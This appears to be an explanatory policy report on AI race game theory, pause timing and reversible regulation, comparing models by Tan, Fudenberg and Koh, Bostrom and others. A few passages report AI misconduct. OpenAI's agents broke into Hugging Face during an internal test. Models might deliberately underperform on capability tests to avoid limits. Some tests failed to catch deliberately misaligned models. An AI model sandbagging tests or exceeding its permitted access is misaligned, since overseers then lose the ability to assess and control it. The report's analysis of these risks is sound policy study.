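For example, let V be 60, I be 20, π be 0.8 and S be zero. If the loss from ruin is 300, leading is worth 48 − 60 − 20 = −32 and following is worth −60. Each state prefers leading by a margin of 28, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If the loss from ruin is 3,000, leading is worth −572 and following is worth −600, so the margin is still 28.

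Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which states deploy despite expecting a loss. It widens with the severity of the catastrophe, D, running from 25 to 100 when D is 300 and from 25 to 775 when D is 3,000. The May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a planner who counts both states' losses. When D is 300, this planner would deploy only for a prize above 175.

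In Tan's race, a state that waits still suffers any ruin its rival causes. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to continue. Because waiting avoids the losses of war, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

With D at 300, guaranteeing the second state about 43% of the prize would raise the threshold for deploying from 25 to the planner's 175. Alternatively, a regulator could make each state deposit 2D before deploying and keep the deposit if the system had no independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral for a global ruin, but thinks the deposit rule could work for smaller disasters.

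### When the shared loss does not cancel

The cancellation comes from comparing leading and following at the same moment. It assumes that somebody will deploy AGI at that moment regardless, and that ruin is equally likely whoever does it.

Suppose instead that the chance of ruin is p if a state moves and h if it holds back, allowing for whatever its rival then does. With S at zero, and ignoring the value of being able to deploy later, the state should move only if

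πV − I > (p − h) × D.

D drops out only if p and h are equal. In the example, the left side is 28. Suppose holding back lowers the total risk from 20% to 15%. If the loss from ruin is 300, the state should still move, because 0.05 × 300 is 15, which is less than 28. If the loss is 3,000, the state should hold back, because 0.05 × 3,000 is 150, which is more than 28.

In Tan's own model, the chance of misalignment falls exponentially with time spent on safety research. If 12 months of research leave a 20% risk, 15 months leave about 13%. A state whose rival needs another three months might therefore reduce the risk by holding back, even if the rival then deploys. It should do so if the loss from ruin would exceed about 420.

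The cancellation is most convincing at the very end of a close race, when both states are ready and neither expects the other to hold back. Before then, the size of the catastrophe can still restrain them. Tan agrees that a leader could afford caution if reliable monitoring showed its rival to be far behind. But if monitoring showed that the rival was about to succeed, a state might rush out an unsafe system.

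The loss also does not cancel if one state is safer than the other. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 60%. Its margin in favour of leading rises from 28 to 28 + 0.2 × 300 = 88, or to 628 if the loss from ruin is 3,000. Tan calls the addition a "saviour premium". With a loss of 300, a state that put its own chance at 70% and its rival's at 80% would instead be better off by 8 if it let the rival go first. If each state believes it is the safer one, which cannot be true of both, the prospect of a worse catastrophe therefore speeds up the race.

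Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race, because it would mainly raise people's estimates of D. But it could also lower h by making each side expect the other to hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents' attacks in 2026. These pauses are only weak evidence against Tan's prediction, because OpenAI and Anthropic are companies and pausing did little to weaken their positions in the race.

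In a 2025 RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached the more hopeful result that two states can maintain restraint if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the study describes states before a race, when each can still choose to cooperate, whereas states already in a race assume the other will accelerate. They disagree largely about whether one side's restraint can change what the other does.

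### Racing to ruin

In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so difficult.

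In their model, two firms improve a technology at the same speed until each decides, irreversibly, to stop. The hazard rate of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good, depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Only further development creates this risk, so once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have already built.

A firm whose rival has stopped should continue as long as another month of development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster that month. Suppose the gain is 3% when its rival is level with it and 2% when the rival never started, because a firm that already has most of the market gains less from getting further ahead. The monthly chance of disaster starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. A monopolist would stop in month 20. If each firm sees at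 once when the other stops, the race ends somewhere between month 20 and month 30. It can't go past month 30 because the extra profit then no longer justifies the danger, so a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too.

If the hazard rose twice as fast, the limits would be months 10 and 15. More danger shortens Fudenberg and Koh's race, but in Tan's it has no effect or makes things worse. This is because each of Fudenberg and Koh's firms wants to stop once the hazard is high, provided the other does, and one firm's stopping causes the other to stop. A firm that stops also keeps its place in the market, whereas a state that holds back in Tan's race lets its rival win everything.

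Fudenberg and Koh's model therefore seems closer to companies improving their systems step by step, while Tan's seems closer to a final step that would give one state decisive power. But the firms in *Racing to Ruin* care only about their own profits. If a disaster would also harm everyone else, even the monopolist's month 20 may be far too late for the public.

### Slow detection and distrust

The race can last much longer if firms learn of each other's decisions late. During the delay, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative numbers, this requires an average delay of more than 15 periods. The threshold is this high because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing until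 disaster strikes.

When detection is faster, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they go past the old limit while each waits for the other. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

The damage is greater when each firm suspects that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, which Fudenberg and Koh consider next. The table applies their formulas, assuming each firm believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

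| Average delay in detecting a stop | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 3.3 periods | They may stop together at once or race forever |
| 1 period | They always race forever |
| 0.5 periods | They race forever with a probability of at most 90% |
| 0.1 periods | They race forever with a probability of at most 39% |

Reducing the detection delay from 3.3 periods to one makes things worse. When detection is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped is exposed to disaster for a long time, so a rational firm may stop on the agreed date without proof. Faster detection makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

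With these numbers, the reversal occurs only if the chance that a rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. Firms that trust each other more than that avoid it. The finding is a reason to check whether a planned improvement in monitoring is large enough, but it doesn't show that countries are generally better off without the improvement.

The model's assumption that stopping is permanent fits AI poorly, because AI companies can restart after a pause, as OpenAI did in October. Fudenberg and Koh say that if companies can restart, the upper limit on the race disappears, and threats to resume could support either an earlier stop or a longer race.

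The danger might also persist after everyone stops, for instance because existing systems remain in use. A firm then compares the profit gain from continuing with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. Suppose the hazard is still rising by 0.1 percentage points a month, the discount rate is 1% a month and another month's work would raise profits by 3%. At a hazard of 1% a month, the ratio is 5%, which exceeds the profit gain, so the firm stops. At 4%, the ratio is only 2%, so it continues. Greater danger can therefore prolong the race in this case too, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

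### Pauses while computing power grows

*Agreements Have a Clock* assigns dates to pauses by a leading country and a follower. It assumes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, which together imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can keep its lead by spending only about 0.9% of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, because the follower's research is slow. But keeping the lead doesn't make the world safe. If the follower races, a monthly cap on the leader's risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most when its systems are near their most capable, which lets the follower's less safe systems almost catch up.

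If the leading country pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 29%. If both countries pause, it falls to 27% with a 12-month pause and 7% with a 24-month pause. These figures start from an assumed 75% risk on the leader's side alone, and they assume the danger ends once the first country reaches the final level of capability. If the other country's systems remain dangerous until it also reaches that level, the risk with a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

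A mutual pause can outlast a unilateral one because neither side is catching up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If the follower secretly resumes work, the extra chips mean that the later it starts, the less time it needs to catch up with the still-paused leader, even if the visible gap between them hasn't changed. The leader then has less time to detect the work and respond.

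The next step in the model is to work out whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0 to each, and successful cheating is worth 3.2 to the cheater. A country caught cheating ends up in the open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovering it in time to respond reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep that chance at 32%, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

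| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. That limit depends on values for the stakes and the price of monitoring that were chosen without evidence. Halving the price extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the price rules out an agreement from the start. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the limit would be 10.9 months. There is less time for an agreement when rivals are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the baseline price.

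The shrinking response time is the more robust result because it appears under all these inputs as long as computing power keeps growing. An agreement that also froze both countries' stocks of chips would therefore avoid it. The countries could also commit to matching their safety research and verify that they do, which in one illustration extends the limit from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

Even while the agreement holds, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of not being caught until it was too late. The monitoring only makes cheating a bad bet on average. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in its main scenario a leader that did nothing about the cheating and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still reach the final level of capability first.

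This calculation also uses milder risks than the rest of the paper. With the scenario's own risks, a leader that discovered cheating would at first prefer waiting to joining a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it from cheating. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

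### One company, one country or a group

The value of waiting depends on how many possible rivals also wait. In the launch-or-hold example, launching is worth 40, and holding is worth 80 − 200k if the country would lose 120 from a rival's launch. The values of k in the table are invented, and for simplicity a company has the same stakes as a country.

| Who holds back | Chance of losing the option (k) | Value of holding | Real option value |
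|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 50% | −20 | 0 |
| All of one country's companies | 10% | 60 | 20 |
| All the leading countries | 0% | 80 | 40 |

A company with domestic rivals a few months behind may have no reason to wait, even if its country has one. A national restriction also binds those rivals, so it can create option value that one company's voluntary pause does not. The size of that value depends on the country's lead over foreign competitors.

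An international agreement removes the remaining risk, but someone has to pay for the monitoring. In the table, an agreement is worth 20 to a country that would hold anyway, so that country should pay no more than 20 for it. If k were 30% for a country acting alone, holding would be worth only 20, so the country would launch, and an agreement would be worth up to 40 to it. Countries least able to wait alone have the most to gain from an agreement, although *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that close rivals would find one harder to enforce.

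### The US–China dialogue

In September, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing described them as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

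In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had made a start by establishing a dialogue with China on AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that he planned to advance the talks in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. He also said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

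As of December 2026, the announced terms include neither a limit on AI development nor inspections. Governments would use the incident channel to warn each other about serious accidents, not to prove that they have stopped. Exchanging testing practices could still weaken the motive to race, because a government that thinks its rival's systems are about as safe as its own has less reason to insist on being first.

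## Pausing early or late in the automation of research

A country that can delay for about 12 months before a rival catches up can use those months only once. It could pause as soon as AI systems take over most AI research, or save the months until its systems are nearly finished. Two papers from 2026 reach almost opposite conclusions. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a pause at the very start lowers the risk most.

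### What another month is worth

Both papers use a version of a rule from a simple model that Damon Binder published in 2021, which is to keep waiting as long as another month removes more risk from later development than the month itself adds. Bostrom summarises this as launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, the hazard rate of disasters from other causes. Suppose a launch today would have an 80% chance of going well, and the background hazard is 1% a year. Waiting a year then lowers the chance of success by 1% of 80%, or 0.8 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a year of safety work would raise that chance by more.

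*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes two dangers that come from AI itself. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates while the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long the advance takes. If operating a model carries a risk of 0.5% a month and the step to the next model carries a risk of 3%, taking six months to make the step instead of three raises the total risk from about 4.5% to about 6%.

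A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. In both papers, the main reason to pause is therefore to allow time for safety research.

### The cost of delay in lives

Bostrom, a philosopher, compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 15 million would die during a three-month pause and about 62 million during a one-year pause. In his view, an earlier launch might have saved many of them, because a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations for later work.

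He first compares launching immediately with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

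The limit is much lower if people can wait for a safer launch. Let p be the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and suppose safety work reduces it at a rate r. A year of waiting removes about rp of the risk. During that year each person also has a chance m₀ = 1/40 of dying from another cause, which costs them the longer life if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is about m₀(1 − p). A small amount, m₁ = 1/1,400, comes off this loss because people also live through the year of waiting. Waiting stops being worthwhile when rp = m₀(1 − p) − m₁, so people should launch once the risk has fallen to

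p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. The table shows how long people should wait, according to the same formula.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
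| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 75% | 7.9 years | 13.2 years | 4.5 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it falls very fast, a short wait provides most of the benefit.

Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. Risk aversion lengthens it again. The best wait also depends on how long a person has left to live. By the same basic formula, someone with ten years left should accept a launch at a 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%.

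However, the formula overstates the harm of a short pause. It assumes a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which implies about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. The actual number is less than a third of that, because most people with decades left to live are unlikely to die soon. At the actual rate of about 0.75% a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6% instead of 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the wait would be roughly a decade instead of eight months.

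### Speed first, then a short pause

The analysis so far assumes that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks safety research will be much more productive once developers have a system that is capable of AGI but not yet in full use. Before then, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can study the real system and use it to help with their research. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns.

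In an invented example, a launch carries a 50% risk. A year of safety work before AGI lowers the risk by a tenth, to 45%, while a year with the finished system lowers it by 70%, to 15%. If only one year is available, it is better used on the finished system. It may even be worth speeding up the work before AGI to reach the stage where safety work is more productive. In many settings of Bostrom's models, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years after AGI becomes possible. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

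A late pause could also show whether the system is dangerous. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, so it averages 50%. Developers run a test each time safety work has lowered the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and hold back after failures, instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

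This is another case of quasi-option value, which here depends on how well the tests detect dangerous systems. If a dangerous system recognised and passed every test, a pass would leave the estimate at 40%. The existing tests that failed to distinguish ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones would be a poor basis for such a plan.

Bostrom also warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than not pausing. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development could move to less careful countries, or into military programmes if the pause exempts national security. Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. A temporary pause could also be extended repeatedly until it became permanent.

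He considers a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, which makes it more useful if safety research is slow but also more likely to outlast its purpose. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections to counting only existing people

Critics object mainly to the choice of whose interests count. Most people want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, even if neither would lengthen their own lives. Leaving this out of the calculation almost guarantees that it will justify very large risks. Bostrom agrees that people care about their grandchildren, which favours waiting, but says they also care about their parents and grandparents, which favours speed. He responds to the broader complaint by saying that he doesn't endorse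 the view as a complete ethics, but thinks it worth working out what one part of a more complex view implies. He adds that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

This reply justifies doing the calculation but gives a government little reason to act on the result alone. One critic changed the model to suppose that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the launch then moves from eight months to almost 11 years away, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. A modest concern for the future changes the answer far more than most of the variations in the paper do. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which did count future generations, found that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

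Another objection concerns the 97% figure. Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone dies. On that reading, the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Few people who accept risky surgery for themselves would accept that trade.

Critics also point out that superintelligence may not be the only route to much longer lives. The paper considers a sharp fall in ordinary death rates before launch and finds that this would make the best pause longer, but it doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. Bostrom accepts that progress in anti-ageing medicine would be a reason to wait, though he thinks it has been slow so far. Some critics add that a failed launch could leave people alive in conditions worse than death, which isn't reflected in a count of life-years.

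### Why the danger comes late and the best pause early

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work. F measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1 between those points. The hazard rate at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger of the current model and all later ones.

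The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A system of safety assessments would lower the risk to about 40%. The model treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start, which means a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. The finding that a year's pause is very useful is therefore largely an assumption, but the model does add a way to compare pauses at different dates.

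When development runs at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. By assumption, each step in capability is more dangerous than the one before, and the last is nine times as dangerous as the first. Because the danger per step grows exponentially, the upper half of the capability scale accounts for (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or three quarters, of the total. Development also speeds up, because research becomes ten times faster as the models improve and an eightfold increase in computing power makes it almost three times faster again. Capability therefore takes 15 months to reach halfway and three months to cover the rest.

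Safety knowledge protects only against danger that is still ahead, so saving the pause for those three months may not be best. The next table shows how the value of a one-month pause changes with its timing, if safety research continues at its usual share of computing power. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard rate over time, and 1.39 corresponds to a 75% risk.

| Month when the pause starts | Danger still ahead | Danger that a month of research removes | Danger of waiting a month | Net gain |
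|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15.1 | 1.04 | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A month of research gradually loses value, while the danger of waiting rises almost eightyfold. After month 15.9, pausing to do ordinary safety research raises the total risk. Also moving the computing power for capability research into safety research delays that point to month 16.7.

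If a developer pauses for a full 12 months at the start, and then follows the development path it would have taken without the pause, the risk falls from 75% to 15%. Starting the pause later does not lower the risk any further. The early models are weak enough that staying with them for a year adds almost no risk.

### When a later pause is better

A later pause could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, or if lessons from weak models do not apply to strong ones. The table gives the results of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* for a 12-month pause when the risk at full speed is 75%.

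| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A later pause makes a noticeable difference only if both are true, and even then the gain is three percentage points. This is partly because capability rises slowly at first. By month 9.2, safety research is only about 22% more productive than at the start, and about 57% of new knowledge will last to the end instead of 50%. Waiting for larger improvements would mean pausing with much more dangerous models.

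If the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18, the case for a later pause is stronger. With both changes, the best start is month 26, which leaves a risk of 25%, compared with 31% for pausing immediately. A government that expects slow progress therefore has more reason to delay its pause, but if productivity is unchanged and knowledge lasts, the best start is still month 0.

A monthly limit on risk restricts the choice further. In the main scenario, the limit is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and development at full speed exceeds it after 13 months. A pause that starts later can't undo that. Meeting the limit also requires cutting the final model's danger by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if all computing power goes to safety research. If safety research were less than 57% as productive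 as assumed, no plan could meet both the monthly risk limit and the 12-month limit on delay.

Under the plan that starts with a year of safety research, customers lose 13% of five years' services. The plan stays within both limits if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The risk of catastrophe is 2% at the assumed productivity and 8% at 69% of it. Customers lose less under the plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research, but the risk is 8% even at the assumed productivity.

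### Restrictions that take effect late

Some restrictions slow development mostly near the end even if they start early. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adjusts each restriction so that it delays no level of capability by more than 12 months. The table shows the change in the 75% risk, in percentage points.

| Restriction | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive |
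|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | −59 | −15 |
| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety | −55 | −21 |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | −12 | −6 |
| Monthly cap on risk | −11 | +24 |
| Only older models may do AI research | −7 | +12 |

The last two do worst because they hold development back when the models are already dangerous to operate. The cap takes effect only as the risk nears the limit, and then keeps the developer at that level of risk for longer. The gap between an old model and a new one also matters most when models are improving fastest. A different way of enforcing the cap could do better, for example if companies added safety research before reaching the limit.

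The effect of a pause also depends on what companies do during it. If they only serve customers, the pause lowers the risk less than a quarter as much as it would if they did safety research.

### Where the two papers disagree

In Bostrom's models, a finished system is dangerous mainly once developers launch it, so they can study it for months at little risk. In the other model, a system is dangerous as soon as it exists, so if a developer stopped just short of the final level and moved its research computing power to safety for three months, the chance of a catastrophe during those months would be about 75%. Safety research would have to be far more productive than assumed to justify such a pause.

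For AI research automation, the second assumption seems closer to current practice. Companies use their newest models for research before releasing them, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A late pause would be much safer if developers could reliably isolate a finished system, but they have not yet shown that they can.

The papers also disagree about the chips that accumulate during a pause. Bostrom fears they will cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the extra chips let a developer move through the most dangerous levels faster, so a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing. This result assumes that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. If it does, Bostrom's worry could be right.

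The 75% risk is also much higher than many other estimates. The paper cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%. A lower figure doesn't change the best date, because it reduces the danger of waiting and the danger still ahead in the same proportion. The required productivity of safety research also stays the same if the monthly limit falls in proportion to the risk. But a lower risk could change whether the pause is worthwhile.

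The next table combines the effect of a 12-month early pause from one paper with the value of a successful launch from the other. It also uses the second paper's constant 1-in-40 death rate, which makes delay look more harmful than it is.

| Risk at full speed | Life expectancy without a pause (years) | Risk after the pause | Life expectancy with the pause (years) | Risk after the pause, research a quarter as productive | Life expectancy in that case (years) |
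|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 350 | 15% | 1,164 | 56% | 605 |
| 25% | 1,050 | 3.3% | 1,322 | 16% | 1,154 |
| 10% | 1,260 | 1.2% | 1,350 | 6.0% | 1,284 |
| 5% | 1,330 | 0.6% | 1,358 | 3.0% | 1,326 |

The pause is worthwhile in every case except the last, where the risk is 5% and safety research is weak. At the actual death rate, it would be worthwhile in that case too. So if early safety research is anywhere near this productive, even someone who cares only about existing people could support a year's pause at the start. The case for moving fast at first depends on early safety research being much less productive than research on a finished system.

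The regulator in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* commits to a plan before learning how productive safety research is, so the model leaves out the option value of saving the pause for later. That value may be small. Suppose the risk is 5%, and safety research is equally likely to be as productive as assumed or a quarter as productive. Pausing at once gives a life expectancy of about 1,342 years. Learning first, without delay, how productive the research is, and pausing only if it is as productive as assumed, gives about 1,344 years. At the higher risks in the table, the regulator would pause whatever it learned, so the information would have no value for this decision.

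## Restrictions and preparations that can be reversed

In the models of early and late pauses, a pause ends on schedule and development resumes where it stopped. Whether a real restriction ends so cleanly depends partly on how a government designs it. In the launch-or-hold example, if the country would lose 120 from a rival's launch, holding is worth 80 − 200k, where k is the chance that holding permanently destroys the option to launch. If k is 25%, holding is worth 30 and launching is worth 40, so the government should launch. If a better-designed restriction reduced k to 15%, holding would be worth 50 and the government should hold, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

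Preparations can instead raise s, the chance that the government could still stop automation after launching it and finding it dangerous. Some preparations don't restrict anyone today.

### Ending a restriction

Supporters of a statute with an expiry date must win a vote in the legislature to renew it, whereas opponents of a permanent statute must win one to repeal it. Either vote can be difficult to win in the United States, where Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock.

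Suppose Congress has a 20% chance each year of passing any given AI bill. A permanent restriction would have a 51% chance of still being in force three years after it was no longer needed. With an expiry date, it would end on that date. But if it were still needed and Congress had only the final year to renew it, it would have an 80% chance of lapsing. Congress could reduce the harm from a lapse by having a lighter rule, such as mandatory reporting, take effect when the restriction expires.

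A ban on regulation can also be hard to undo. In June 2025 a US budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI, which the Senate later removed by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the moratorium or to replace the state laws with substantial federal rules. They want Congress to decide how to regulate AI before it stops the states from doing so.

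A government can also end a restriction when companies meet a stated condition. It might lift a pause once outside testers have tried and failed to break out of a company's research systems. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could loosen its limit on risk if China accelerated, and respond in kind if China adopted similar rules. Stated conditions also help investors, who can track a company's progress towards them instead of guessing the result of a future vote.

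However, companies would have a strong motive to influence whatever the government measured. The AI Futures Project warns that they might make their models deliberately underperform on tests of research ability to avoid tighter limits. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on research tasks, and by having AI systems check the company's work for signs that it had trained its models to do badly.

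### Keeping revenue and staff

A restriction is easier to reverse if companies can still pay their researchers and buy chips. IFP proposes that when AI research automation crosses a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. IFP wants the government to plan these moves in advance, including how to keep the companies commercially viable.

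The AI Futures Project would start its minimum share of computing power for safety research at about 5%, so that little would go wrong even if companies used all of it to make models more capable. The share could rise to 25% once the publication rules were working. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customers' use. Otherwise, an outside firm could produce training data on the chips reserved for customers and pass it back.

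But keeping the chips in use also makes a sudden end to the restriction more dangerous. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every six months, and for a year the government cuts the share for capability research from 50% to 5%. By the end of the year, total computing power has quadrupled. If the government then lifts the limit all at once and the share returns to 50%, computing power for capability research rises tenfold, to four times its level before the restriction.

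The AI Futures Project calls such a stock of chips "dry tinder" and worries about it mainly under long international agreements. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for these agreements, but considers this less important for a domestic restriction, which would be shorter. A government could also raise the share in stages and halt the increase if tests went badly.

### Limits that change with the evidence

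*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which covers risks from climate to AI, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. People know little about these technologies at first, and the technologies keep changing, so regulators should periodically review and update their rules. New technologies can also carry small chances of extreme harm or benefit, which regulators should identify beforehand and plan for with scenarios. Companies may evade a rule, or the public may turn against it, so regulators should prepare to cope with harms they fail to prevent.

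Periodic review isn't enough to make a rule adaptive. The EU's AI Act provides for yearly reviews of prohibited and high-risk uses and a review of governance every four years. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* calls both intervals "glacial" in digital time. It adds that the European Commission can propose revisions when the technology or its risks change, but doesn't have to.

How easily a threshold can be changed also depends on which part of government sets it. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed the bill, but Winter and Bullock use it to show how quickly a fixed number can become obsolete. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a state-of-the-art reasoning model, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Had SB 1047 become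 law, changing its threshold would have required another bill, while an agency could have updated its own definition much faster. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies are less accountable to voters, and would limit their powers and keep them under congressional and White House oversight.

For AI research automation, the AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the minimum shares of computing power according to an index of model capabilities. If models improved faster than expected, companies would have to leave more chips to customers. Like the adaptive speed limit in *Technology Speed Limits*, this would let regulators respond to good news as well as bad. A limit that could only tighten would protect against loss of control but could cause a country to lose its lead permanently.

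Frequent adjustments could also discourage investors, as Bernanke's bad news principle implies. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing the formula in advance, though companies would then know which score to influence.

### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock call their strategy of preparing to regulate, without doing much of it yet, "radical optionality". It depends on four assumptions:

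- There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what these systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society can best handle them.
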